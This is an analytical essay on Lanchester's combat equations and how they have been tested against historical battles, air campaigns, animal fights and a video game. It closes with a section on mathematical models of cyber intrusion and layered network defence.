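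Armstrong (2015), in *The Salvo Combat Model with Area Fire*, worked out what happens if the attackers know only roughly where their targets are. If Blue spreads its missiles evenly over P possible locations, Red's losses are

(fB/P − d)R/s

Blue does damage only if fB/P is greater than d. This threshold has the same form as the one for replacement, with interceptions in place of growth, and it also depends on the number of Blues, not on how far they outnumber Red.

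In Armstrong's example, both sides fire blindly into 20 locations. Red has better ships, so it needs only four to do any damage, while Blue needs eleven. The results of small changes in the starting numbers are striking:

| Ships at start | Ships after one exchange | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Blue, 5 Red | 7.5 Blue, 2.5 Red | Neither side can do further damage |
| 13 Blue, 5 Red | 6.5 Blue, 3.5 Red | Red gradually destroys Blue |
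| 15 Blue, 4 Red | 12 Blue, 2 Red | Blue gradually destroys Red |

A force below the threshold can still do damage by firing at fewer locations. Four Blue ships have 16 missiles, too few to fire even one at each of the 20 locations, and each Red ship can intercept two. If Blue instead fires four missiles at each of four locations, a Red ship at any of them intercepts two and is disabled by the other two. Blue misses any ships elsewhere, but if five Red ships are spread at random across the 20 locations, it disables one on average.

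### Withdrawal

Most of these calculations continue until one side has nobody left, which is one reason Epstein (1985), in *The Calculus of Conventional War*, set out to analyse war without Lanchester's equations. As *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* explains, he also objected that defenders in the equations cannot trade space for time, since giving up ground does not change how long a battle lasts.

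Withdrawal greatly affects compounding because the larger side loses the fewest men per enemy casualty at the end of a battle. If 500 Reds leave the rifle battle against 1,000 Blues after losing 100 men, Blue has lost 46, and its exchange ratio is 0.46 instead of the 0.27 it would reach if Red fought to the last man.

Red may then bring its force back up to 500 and fight again. If it does this repeatedly and Blue gets no reinforcements, Blue loses 258 men in removing 500 Reds, almost twice as many as in a single fight to the finish, because Red starts each fight at full strength. A Blue force of 2,000 would lose 116, compared with 64 in a single fight. A larger Blue force still loses fewer men for each Red it removes.

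The formulas in *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War* show how much a retreat can reduce losses. If the defenders' limit for daily losses is 30% and they lose 65% in a day, defenders who had been standing still withdraw at half their maximum speed the next day. That halves the attackers' rate of loss and, if the exchange ratio is fixed, the number of defenders lost for a given attack. If the defenders withdraw at maximum speed, neither side loses anyone. An army defending a city may be unable to retreat, but guerrillas with no territory to hold lose very little by leaving.

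## Tests on battles, animals and simulations

The total losses of a single battle cannot show which law it followed. Suppose 1,000 Blues wipe out 500 Reds and lose 200 men. This would happen under the linear law if each Red had 0.4 times a Blue's kill rate, and under the square law if the multiple were 1.44. Nobody knows the true kill rates beforehand, so the totals fit both laws exactly. The laws differ only in the losses they predict during the battle. When half the Reds have fallen, Blue has lost 100 men under the linear law and 146 under the square law.

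A fair test therefore needs the strength and losses of both sides for each day, or preferably for each separate fight, but such records are rare. The alternative is to compare totals from many battles fought at different odds, which means assuming that the battles differed only in the size of the forces. In *Putting the art before the force*, Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) call this an "astounding assumption".

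### Totals from many battles

An analyst with totals from many battles can plot the logarithm of a side's losses per enemy loss against the logarithm of the odds it faced. The slope should be α − 1, where α is the exponent in βB^α. This gives a slope of 1 under the square law and 0 under the linear law.

In 1962 Willard fitted such lines to land battles fought between 1618 and 1905. According to Fain, Willard divided the battles in several ways and got slopes from −0.27 to −0.87, most of them around −0.5. (Fain's article swaps the names of the two laws, but its equation gives a slope of 1 for the square law.) A slope of −0.5 means an exponent of only 0.5. Taken literally, this means that a side that doubled its superiority lost 41% more men for each enemy casualty. Willard pointed out that troops would then have to become deadlier as they suffered losses, and concluded that his results did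 not justify using Lanchester's equations for large battles.

Fain repeated the analysis on 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days, and got a slope of −0.59. The odds accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the casualty ratios. Fain then replaced the number of men with a combat power score that allowed for weapons, terrain, weather and the defenders' position, and sometimes for morale and leadership. The slope rose to 0.47, but it no longer measured the effect of numbers alone. The scores still accounted for only 9% of the variation.

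The law that fitted best seemed to vary with the type of engagement. When troops attacked a fortified position, their losses seemed to follow the square law and the defenders' losses the linear law, as in Deitchman's model of an ambush. Against prepared positions and hasty defences, the attackers' losses seemed to follow the linear law and the defenders' the square law. In delaying actions, both sides' losses seemed to follow the square law. Fain called these conclusions very tentative, because each group was small and choosing the better fit was partly a matter of judgement.

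Numbers were also a poor guide to who would win. Most attackers in Italy outnumbered the defenders by between 1.5 and 4 to 1, but only 34 of the 60 attacks succeeded. Fain found that the force ratio was a poor predictor of success in Willard's battles, and Robert Helmbold, one of Osipov's translators, also found that it predicted poorly.

This does not refute the square law, because commanders do not choose their numbers at random. Suppose Blue makes three attacks, each on 500 Reds, and the Reds are better placed each time. Blue knows this, and for each attack sends 20% more men than it would need for an even fight.

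| Kill rate of each Red relative to each Blue | Blues sent | Blues lost | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 268 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 537 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 1,800 | 805 | 1.61 |

Every attack follows the square law exactly, and Blue wins each one with 55% of its men left. But an analyst who knew only the numbers would see the exchange ratio triple as the odds improved from 1.2:1 to 3.6:1. The fitted slope would be −1, even worse than Willard's.

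### Iwo Jima

J. H. Engel published the best-known evidence for the square law in 1954. American forces invaded Japanese-held Iwo Jima on 19 February 1945 with 54,000 men, and another 6,000 landed on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. American records give the number still in action on each of 36 days. Engel knew only that the Japanese had about 21,500 men at the start and practically none at the end.

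He used the square law itself to estimate the missing figures. He divided the Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths to get a kill rate of 0.0106 Japanese per American per day. With this rate he calculated how many Japanese should have been left each day, and from those figures he estimated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, about five times the American rate. The calculated curve of American strength looked very close to the real one.

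Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, measured how closely Engel's curve fit the data using R², which is 1 when a model matches the data exactly and 0 when it does no better than the average of the data. Engel's curve scored 0.994, the best linear law 0.903, and a third rule, the logarithmic law, 0.941. Under the logarithmic law, each side's losses are proportional to its own numbers and do not depend on the enemy's, as they might if most casualties came from disease.

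When Stymfal let the exponents vary, the best fit had losses rising with the number of attackers to the power 1.05 and unaffected by the number of targets, which is almost exactly the square law. However, a wide range of other exponents also scored above 0.99. According to Stymfal, this is because a model only has to match the American figures. Between the first day and the last, Japanese strength in the model can take whatever values produce the right American losses.

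The scores are also high because Stymfal compared strengths instead of losses. Every model included the two known landings, so they all reproduced the largest jumps in the curve. About three quarters of the 20,865 American losses came in the first 18 days. The square law explains this by the falling number of Japanese still shooting, but any other law in which Japanese fire weakens would also explain it.

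Iwo Jima was also an unusually favourable case because the Japanese had no reinforcements, could not retreat, and fought almost to the last man. Deitchman's equations might suit the battle better, since the defenders were in caves and bunkers. Stymfal gave both sides the same exponents and suggested trying different ones, but such a test would show little without daily Japanese figures.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

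In the 1990s, two databases let researchers test the laws with daily figures for both sides. One covers the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944 and the Allied counterattack. The other covers the southern half of the battle of Kursk, which German and Soviet forces fought in July 1943.

In *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1995), Bracken combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into a single weighted measure of strength. He tried many combinations of exponents on ten days of the campaign, with an extra factor for whichever side was attacking, and the linear law fitted best. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), Fricker used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted, and that a side's losses depended mainly on its own strength. D. S. Hartley placed the campaign between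 the linear and logarithmic laws.

In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) explained that people kept getting different answers from the same campaign because many combinations of exponents fit about equally well. A small change in method can therefore greatly change which combination fits best. None of them fits very well. According to Pincombe and colleagues, R² for the Ardennes was about 0.3 with weighted strengths and below 0.1 with soldiers alone, whichever law Lucas and Turkes used.

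One reason for the poor fits is that many of the soldiers in the databases were not fighting. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, counted the forces in three ways: all combat units, units in contact with the enemy, and units that were fighting. The table gives the odds on 5 July, the first full day of the German attack, and the correlation between German losses and Soviet strength over fourteen days. A correlation of 1 would mean that losses rose and fell exactly in step with strength, and a negative correlation means that losses tended to fall as strength rose.

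| Units counted | Soviet soldiers per German soldier, 5 July | Correlation between German losses and Soviet strength | Law that Dinges thought the correlations suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combat units | 1.68 | 0.91 | Square |
| Units in contact | 0.69 | −0.56 | Logarithmic |
| Units fighting | 0.34 | 0.63 | Linear |

The Soviets had far more men on the southern front, but on 5 July almost three times as many Germans as Soviets were fighting. An analyst could find support for any of the three laws by choosing which troops to count. Dinges got the best fits by counting only the fighting units, with an R² of 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law.

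Even among the fighting units, numbers mattered much less than what each side was trying to do. On 5 July, 85,000 Soviet soldiers defended prepared positions against 248,000 Germans and lost 1.4 men for each German casualty. On 12 July, the Soviets counterattacked near Prokhorovka with 253,000 men against 263,000. The ratio of Soviet to German troops had nearly tripled, so under the square law with constant kill rates, the Soviets should have lost about 0.5 men for each German casualty, but they lost seven.

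Analysts can allow for such changes by giving each phase of a battle its own kill rates. Lucas and Dinges divided Kursk into four phases in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004). Pincombe and colleagues report that R² then rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But predicting each day's losses from the average for its phase, without using the number of soldiers, also gave about 0.8, so most of the improvement came from knowing the phase. Hartley and Helmbold had similarly found that American losses in the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War fitted better when treated as three separate battles than as one. They regarded the square law as neither proved nor disproved.

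Pincombe and colleagues found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses at Kursk rose as the Soviets became more numerous, with a correlation of 0.70. This is the opposite of what the square law predicts, but it agrees with the logarithmic law. One possible explanation is that commanders matched their forces to the threat they expected. Each side's numbers would then rise with the enemy's, so losses caused by a larger enemy force would seem to result from a side's own larger numbers. The two sides' strengths were correlated at 0.6, but Pincombe and colleagues doubted that this could explain the result, because their ratios showed no sign of an underlying square or linear law.

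Using ammunition records, they multiplied the weight of German small-arms ammunition fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers and found that the result had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. The linear law predicts this if one counts shots instead of shooters. But from the fourth day on, the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the fight. The equations use the number of soldiers as a substitute for the amount of fire, so they could fail at Kursk even if more shots caused more casualties as expected.

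The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester Equations*, written by the manager of both database projects, says the equations "failed" on the Ardennes and Kursk. That is a fair judgment of constant kill rates applied to whole armies.

### Air combat

*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) found that air combat does not fit the square law, although Lanchester expected it to. The paper used daily sorties and losses from the Battle of Britain in 1940 to estimate a separate exponent for each air force. The best estimates were 0.8 for the Royal Air Force (RAF) and 1.3 for the German Luftwaffe. Doubling its own sorties would have made the RAF about 1.7 times as strong, and the Luftwaffe about 2.5 times. The Pacific air war of 1942–45 gave a similar pattern, with exponents of 1.3 for the Americans, who attacked for most of it, and 0.9 for the Japanese.

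The attackers therefore seem to have gained more from numbers than the defenders, though neither came close to the square law. In both campaigns, the odds accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the exchange ratio.

The results depended heavily on the choice of loss figures. RAF pilots claimed more victories than they won, especially on days of heavy fighting. Using their claims instead of the true German losses changes the exponents to 1.5 for the RAF and 0.8 for the Luftwaffe, and the advantage of numbers appears to shift to the other side.

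RAF commanders disagreed about the value of greater numbers. Keith Park sent up squadrons as soon as they were ready, while Trafford Leigh-Mallory preferred to gather several into a "Big Wing", which often arrived after the bombers had reached their targets. An Air Ministry meeting in October 1940 agreed that the more the RAF outnumbered the enemy, the more aircraft it would shoot down. Horwood and colleagues accept this but argue that the RAF instead needed to destroy more enemy aircraft for each one it lost.

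The American air strategist John Warden later argued that loss rates improve by more than the odds do. He relied on a 1970 study of monthly figures from Korea and of twelve campaigns in the Second World War. Horwood and colleagues found no such effect in the Korean figures. The Second World War campaigns appeared to support it, but each figure combined many fights, and the campaigns differed in the quality of their aircraft and crews as well as in numbers. Helmbold called the mistake of ignoring such differences "the constant fallacy". This mistake can create false evidence for the square law as easily as it hides the law in the example of Blue's three attacks.

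The best air data come from Vietnam, where American records describe individual encounters between January 1965 and July 1967. Horwood and colleagues examined 82 encounters between North Vietnamese aircraft and American F-4 fighters, and 157 with F-105 fighter-bombers. American losses did not depend significantly on the number of aircraft on either side. North Vietnamese losses to F-4s rose with the number of aircraft on both sides, but the two numbers together explained only 23% of the variation. North Vietnamese losses to F-105s rose slightly with the number of North Vietnamese aircraft alone.

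A larger group of F-4s therefore shot down more aircraft without losing more of its own. Judged by the exchange ratio, numbers compounded for the Americans in these fights. Under the square law, American losses should also have risen with the number of North Vietnamese aircraft, but they did not. The North Vietnamese did best in small groups, since larger groups lost more aircraft without shooting down more American ones. Most encounters involved fewer than ten aircraft on each side and many ended with no losses, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

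These encounters were also a small part of the air war. The Americans lost 526 aircraft over North Vietnam in the bombing campaign of 1965–68. Enemy fighters shot down 42 of them, and anti-aircraft guns and missiles accounted for the rest. Defeating the fighters would not have reduced the fire from the ground.

### Ants, chimpanzees and a video game

Experiments on animals avoid some of these problems because the experimenter can choose the numbers and keep the fighters the same. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes separate duels from attacks in which members of the larger group gang up on isolated opponents. These two extremes of group fighting match Lanchester's two laws.

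The review of quantitative studies in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* found that larger groups usually win fights between animal groups, as both laws predict. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and more scattered groups were less likely to win.

*Chimpanzees and the Mathematics of Battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) applied the square law to wild chimpanzees. It used experiments in which researchers played recorded calls to see when chimpanzees would approach an apparent intruder. A model based on the square law predicted the chimpanzees' willingness to approach. The model also implied that, when each side has several members, chimpanzees should join a fight only if they outnumber their opponents by 1.5 to one. These results are evidence about when chimpanzees think a fight is worth the risk, but they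 do not show how many would die in one.

Plowes and Adams (2005) staged battles between groups of fire ants in different proportions and counted the deaths. Contrary to the square law, a group's fighting strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, so the relative losses of the two sides depended little on which was larger.

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, varied the battlefield as well as the numbers. They began with the video game *Age of Empires II*, pitting strong Teutonic Knights against weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, a single Knight beat up to four Swordsmen on open ground and lost to five or more. *Ant warfare* (2023), by Lymbery and colleagues, describes larger battles in which a small army of Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen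 in the open. On maps where water split up the attackers, nine Knights could beat as many as 70.

Lymbery and colleagues concluded that the game clearly followed Lanchester's laws, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The figures support the predicted effect of terrain but do not determine an exponent. Under either law, nine Knights can match nine times as many Swordsmen as one Knight can. If the army on open ground also had nine Knights and the square law held there exactly, each Knight would be worth about 31 Swordsmen in quality, and nine Knights could have held off almost 280 in pure duels. The rise from 50 to 70 would then correspond to an exponent of about 1.7, so the obstacles would have removed only part of the advantage of numbers.

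The researchers then staged real battles between two species of ant. Australian meat ants, about 8 millimetres long, won every duel against invasive Argentine ants, about 2 millimetres long. Groups of 20 meat ants faced between 5 and 200 Argentine ants in plastic containers that were either bare or had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. The meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle. More meat ants died when they faced more opponents, but fewer died in the containers with strips than in the bare ones.

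All the Argentine ants died each time, so when fewer meat ants died, the meat ants had lost fewer of their own for each opponent killed. The species and the numbers on each side stayed the same, so the strips alone changed that ratio. This is strong evidence that the shape of the battlefield affects how much numbers matter, and it avoids the constant fallacy.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the square law itself. To beat ten times their number, the meat ants must have been more than 10 times as good as their opponents under the linear law, or more than 100 times as good under the square law. The outcome of the fight can't show which law applied, but the rise in meat ant deaths could. As long as the meat ants were far stronger, a tenfold increase in Argentine ants would raise meat ant deaths about a hundredfold under the square law, but only about tenfold under the linear law.

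Lymbery and colleagues suggest the result may help explain why invasive ants do well on disturbed land. Clearing undergrowth and debris leaves open ground where large colonies can surround bigger native ants. They propose that putting natural debris back might help the native species.

### Wrong law or mixed battles

These results could mean that the square law is wrong for real fights. Or, as Willard thought, large battles may mix small fights that follow different laws, in which case figures for a whole army cannot reveal any of those laws. Bracken expected the square law to hold when both sides concentrated their forces, and the linear law to hold when a campaign broke up into small engagements in which the larger side did not usually outnumber its opponent.

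Adding fights together can hide a law even if every fight follows it. Suppose ten Blues meet five Reds, both sides use area fire, and Blue loses one man. On a day with ten such fights, Blue has 100 men against 50 and loses ten. An analyst who applies the linear law to the daily totals expects 100 losses, because both sides' numbers have risen tenfold. Actual losses have risen only tenfold, as the square and logarithmic laws would both predict. Horwood and colleagues warn that this effect makes the laws harder to tell apart. It also understates the gap between attackers' and defenders' exponents, so the true gap in the Battle of Britain was probably larger than 0.5.

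The best support for this second reading comes from Kursk. The equations fitted better when Dinges left out units that were not fighting, and which law appeared to fit depended on the choice of units. But aggregation cannot explain the results from separate fights. The fire ants fought in single battles under controlled conditions, and the square law still failed. The Vietnam data also cover individual encounters and show no square law that holds for both sides, though this evidence is weaker because each fight involved so few aircraft.

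A simple mixture of the two laws does not explain Willard's results either. Battles that combine duels, area fire and aimed fire should give slopes between 0 and 1, but all of Willard's slopes were negative, as was Fain's for Italy. Something else must have varied with the odds, and the most likely candidates are the quality of the troops and the strength of their positions. The example of Blue's three attacks shows how a sensible commander could produce such a slope, and Prokhorovka shows how strongly a change from defence to attack can affect losses.

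The evidence therefore counts heavily against using the square law as a general rule for armies, air forces or ant colonies. It counts much less against the claim that numbers compound when every unit can reach a target and each loss reduces a side's fire, because few of the tests checked whether those conditions held. The fire ants, for example, may have fought one on one, in which case the linear law would be expected to apply.

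An experiment could settle this more directly by combining the two ant studies. Researchers would stage fights in open and obstructed arenas, vary the numbers on both sides, and record the time of every death and how many opponents were attacking each ant. If the square law's conditions matter as Lanchester thought, the exponent should be close to 2 where several ants can attack one and close to 1 where they can't.

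## Mathematical models of cyber conflict

Soldiers and ants killed in a fight are lost permanently, but a hacked computer can often be repaired. Researchers who applied combat equations to computer networks therefore had to decide what counts as a loss. Some kept soldiers or ships as the fighting units and modeled cyber attacks as making them less effective. Others left armies out and calculated how likely intruders are to get into a network, or how long they can stay there.

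### Losing a network in the middle of a battle

Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, studied a battle in which Red disrupts the communications that Blue uses to coordinate its forces. The model keeps the square law's equations but lets Blue's kill rate change with time:

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −β(t)B

The cyber attack causes no deaths itself, but the rate β(t) drops suddenly when it succeeds and returns to normal when Blue restores its network. Yildiz, a Turkish naval officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, took the sudden drop from an earlier model by Harrison Schramm and added the recovery.

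Suppose Osipov's 1,000 Blues fight 800 Reds, and Red's cyber attack halves Blue's kill rate of 0.04 while it lasts. Without the attack, the battle would take 27.5 units of time.

| When the cyber attack works | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Never | Blue wins with 600 left |
| From 0 to 10 units of time | Blue wins with 341 left |
| From 10 to 20 | Blue wins with 506 left |
| From 20 to 30 | Blue wins with 575 left |
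| From the start, with no recovery | Red wins with 374 left |

An early disruption harms Blue more than a later one because the Reds who survive because of it keep shooting for the rest of the battle. Blue can still win after an attack at the start if it recovers within about 18 units of time, but if the attack comes after 5.4 units, Blue wins even without recovering.

Blue's fighting strength still grows with the square of its numbers in this model. Halving its kill rate for the whole battle halves that strength, which has the same effect as starting with 29% fewer troops. But the analyst chooses the size and duration of the disruption, so the model can't predict whether a larger team of hackers would cause more disruption, or whether a larger repair team would restore the network sooner.

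### Malware that spreads through a force

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, combined Lanchester's equations with a model of an epidemic, so that malware spreads from one unit to another while the battle goes on. The epidemic model, which dates from 1927, divides a population into those who can catch a disease, those who have it and those who have recovered. Yildiz sets it out as follows, with S for susceptible units, I for infected ones and V for those that Blue has repaired and protected:

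dS/dt = −ψSI

dI/dt = ψSI − γI

dV/dt = γI

The spread rate ψ is the rate at which each infected unit infects each susceptible one, and γ is the rate at which Blue repairs infected units. To add a battle in a simple way, let Red spread its fire evenly over all B = S + I + V Blue units, and let an infected Blue have only a fraction η of its normal kill rate:

dS/dt = −ψSI − ρRS/B

dI/dt = ψSI − γI − ρRI/B

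dV/dt = γI − ρRV/B

dR/dt = −β(S + ηI + V)

Schramm and Gaver derived a rule for deciding when an analyst has to model the spread explicitly. The need depends on how fast the malware spreads relative to the length of the battle. Suppose one of 1,000 Blues is infected at the start, and Blue repairs nothing. Ignoring battle losses, the malware reaches half the force after ln(999)/(1,000ψ) units of time. If ψ is 0.005, that takes 1.4 units, so in a battle lasting 27.5 units one could treat the whole force as infected from the beginning. If ψ is 0.00005, it takes 138 units, and one could ignore the malware. If ψ is 0.0005, it takes 13.8 units, about half the battle, and neither simplification works. Red could avoid this delay by releasing the malware before the battle.

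In the simple equations above, infections increase only if ψS is greater than γ + ρR/B. This resembles the replacement threshold for guerrillas who recruit, since repair and battle losses remove infected units as new ones appear. A larger force can be more vulnerable because each infected machine can reach more others. With ψ at 0.0005 and 800 Reds, 1,000 Blues can stop the malware if they repair an infected unit within about 2.1 units of time on average, but 2,000 Blues have only about one unit of time. The extra Blues do not speed up the malware if each machine communicates with a fixed number of others, or if Blue divides its network into separate parts. Schramm and Gaver also considered a force divided by physical position and network connections, including one with units at the front and in the rear.

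Infecting half of Blue's units does less damage than killing them, even if infected units can't fire at all. Under the square law, killing half cuts Blue's strength to a quarter, while infecting half only halves it, because infected units still draw some of Red's fire away from the others. Red would have to know which units were infected, and ignore them, to get the same benefit as from killing them.

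Yildiz extended the model so that both sides could infect each other. The fighting units are still soldiers, ships or other physical forces, and the malware only changes how well they fight. Blue cannot reduce the number of hackers by firing at them, and Red can attack a repaired machine again unless the machine stays protected. These models therefore do not describe AI agents fighting other AI agents. They support squaring the number of soldiers in a battle, but not the number of agents defending a network.

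### How long an intruder can stay

In *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, Spey and Rogozinski (2024) modelled a conflict fought entirely inside computer networks. They developed the model at CNA, an American research organisation, with US Navy funding. Each side has teams of intruders, a stock of offensive "weapons" such as malware or stolen accounts, and a set of defensive "tools" such as firewalls or routines for reviewing logs. The model also tracks where each team is and how much longer it needs to reach its target.

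An intruder starts outside the enemy's network and waits for a timer to run out, which represents the work of getting in. A second timer represents the search for a target. At the target, the intruder can disable an enemy tool or weapon, or collect points that stand for benefits outside the network, such as stolen intelligence. While it is inside, every tool has a chance of detecting it at each step. The chance that all n tools miss it is

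p_f = (1 − p₁/w)(1 − p₂/w) … (1 − pₙ/w)

where p₁ to pₙ measure how good each tool is at detection, and w measures how hard the weapon is to detect. If p_f stays constant, the average number of checks an intruder survives is p_f/(1 − p_f). More intrusions end at the first check than at any later one, because an intruder can only be caught at the tenth check if it has survived the first nine.

Spey and Rogozinski compared this pattern with a public database of security incidents. They had to separate the records by the unit of time each organisation used, because people tended to round to whole weeks, months or years.

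| Unit of time | Intrusions | Fitted chance of staying undetected for one more unit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 203 | 75% | 0.95 |
| Weeks | 113 | 67% | 0.79 |
| Months | 663 | 77% | 0.83 |
| Years | 266 | 69% | 0.95 |

They considered the model consistent with the data. The support is weaker than the R² values suggest, because sorting intrusions by unit of time also roughly sorts them by length. The fitted chance of staying undetected is about the same for a day in the first group as for a year in the last, so no single detection rate could explain all four groups. The database also omits intrusions that nobody discovered or reported.

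If an intruder survives for an average of two years and the defenders check for it on each of 220 working days a year, it lasts an average of 440 checks, so the defenders have only a 0.23% chance of detecting it at each one. If they have five equally good tools, each tool has about one chance in 2,200 per check. With 100 tools, each has about one chance in 44,000. Spey and Rogozinski concluded that intruders must be several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them.

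The size of that advantage depends partly on how often defenders check in the model. If they checked once a month, the same two-year intrusion would last an average of 24 checks, and each of the five tools would have about one chance in 120 of detecting it at each check. The low chances could also mean that some tools cannot detect the weapon at all, since the model's probabilities include that possibility. The result is therefore better evidence that long intrusions require a very low detection rate than that the intruders are thousands of times more skilled.

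Adding tools shortens the average intrusion roughly in proportion. If the defenders in the example go from five tools to ten, the average falls from 440 checks to 220. Spey and Rogozinski point out that adding an eleventh tool to a network with ten helps no more than making all ten about 10% better, so they suggest improving the existing tools or training the people who use them. Extra tools have a larger effect on an intruder that needs a long time to finish its work. Its chance of surviving 440 checks is 37% with five tools, 14% with ten and 2% with twenty, because doubling the number of tools squares the chance.

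Extra intruders also give their side more chances to succeed, unless they all depend on the same weapon. Defenders who find and neutralise a weapon can eject every team using it.

Although each side can disable the other's tools and weapons, Spey and Rogozinski found that a side did better by ignoring them and collecting points. Destroying one of twenty equal tools lengthens an average intrusion by only about 5%, and losing a spare weapon makes no difference until a team runs short. They acknowledge that the scoring partly produced this result, because a side never loses points and wins by collecting them. The result still poses a problem for applying the square law to networks, because an intruder who removes one tool among many gains very little protection, whereas a rifleman who removes an opponent makes his own side safer.

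### Independent attempts and layers of defence

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) what would happen if AI allowed attackers to make huge numbers of attempts that really differed from one another. Lohn considered a target behind several layers, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions, all of which an attacker has to pass.

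Let n be the number of layers, p the chance that one layer fails to stop an attempt, and N the number of attempts. If all failures are independent, one attempt gets through with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts and each layer stops 90% of those that reach it, so p is 0.1. Three layers let through one attempt in a thousand on average. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, so the chance of a breach is 63%. A fourth layer reduces that to 9.5%.

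| Independent attempts | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Each extra layer that stops 90% of attempts cancels a tenfold increase in attempts. When the chance of a breach is small, N is approximately L/pⁿ, so the number of attempts attackers need grows exponentially with the number of layers. Lohn's earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (2019), noted that each additional attacker calls for fewer extra defences than the one before. Three layers that each stop 95.4% of attempts are as good as four that each stop 90%.

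Weak layers also work, but the defender needs more of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach at 0.1% against five attempts. Adding seventeen more layers would be enough to keep the chance at that level against five million attempts.

Speed can matter more than the number of attackers. In another version of the model, every layer eventually gives way, but the defenders may detect the attacker first. If λ is the rate of detection and τ is the time needed to get past one layer, an attacker passes all n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). When λτ is 1, the defender needs 21 layers to keep the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds to about 0.1%, and 35 layers for a trillion attempts. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, λτ falls to 0.5, and about 27 of the million attempts would get through the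 21 layers. The defender would need twice as many layers to restore the original protection. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Shared weaknesses and attackers who learn

The layers calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Lohn notes that the attempts in a large attack by a worm or a network of hijacked computers usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they repeat the same technique. If all 1,000 attempts are identical, they are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt, and three layers hold with a probability of 99.9%. If the attempts use ten different methods, each repeated a hundred times, the chance of a breach is about 1%. A million copies of an AI model would therefore gain little from their numbers if they all tried the same things.

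Defences can also share a weakness, so buying more security products helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bypassing every layer at once, for example through a stolen administrator account. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of a breach is at least 63%, no matter how many layers the defender adds.

Learning helps attackers much more than repetition does. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer holds against the first attempt, but the attacker then knows how to defeat it. The attacker needs only two attempts per layer, or eight for four layers. In a less extreme case, the attacker has the usual chance p of breaking each layer, but broken layers stay broken. The attacker then fails an average of n(1 − p)/p times before breaking all n layers. With p at 0.1, that is 27 failures for three layers and 36 for four. The fourth layer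 adds only nine failures on average, though it makes a breach far less likely when every attempt starts afresh.

Defenders therefore have to catch learning attackers before they finish. Lohn considered 100,000 attackers who do not share what they learn, facing 15 layers of defense that each take about 20 attempts to break. The defenders detect 5% of attempts and repair whatever an attacker has broken after catching it. Lohn calculated that the chance of even one breach was below 5%.

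That calculation underestimates the risk of a breach because it uses the average number of failures, 285, for every attacker. Some attackers are lucky and get through much sooner, with fewer chances of being caught. Accounting for them raises one attacker's chance of success from about one in 2.2 million to one in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, a breach is then about 99% likely. The defenders would need 22 layers, not 15, to bring that below 5%.

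Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction, since each tenfold increase in attackers calls for only three or four more layers. In Lohn's approximation, doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of breaking each one or the detection rate has the same effect. But when the model allows for luck, doubling the layers reduces the chance of a breach to about 0.02%, while doubling the difficulty or the detection rate leaves it at around 1%.

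The result also depends on attackers keeping their discoveries to themselves. Lohn thought they would be reluctant to share widely in case defenders were listening. If all 100,000 attackers shared and the defenders never repaired the broken layers, the attackers would need only about 285 failures in total, and the defenders would catch about 14 attackers before the rest got in. But if each capture led the defenders to repair every layer for everyone, sharing would gain the attackers nothing. Lohn's model leaves out this wider benefit of repairs, so it could underestimate the defenders' chances.

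### What defenders gain by doubling

The table shows how the defender's position changes in each kind of model. In the first row, half of Blue's units are always infected and unable to fire, and Blue faces 500 equally effective Red units. Each layer in the last two rows stops 90% of first attempts.

| Model | What the defender doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malware during a battle | Fighting units, from 1,000 to 2,000 | Blue's losses fall from 293 to 129 |
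| Spey and Rogozinski's intrusions | Tools, from 5 to 10 | An average stay falls from 440 checks to 220 |
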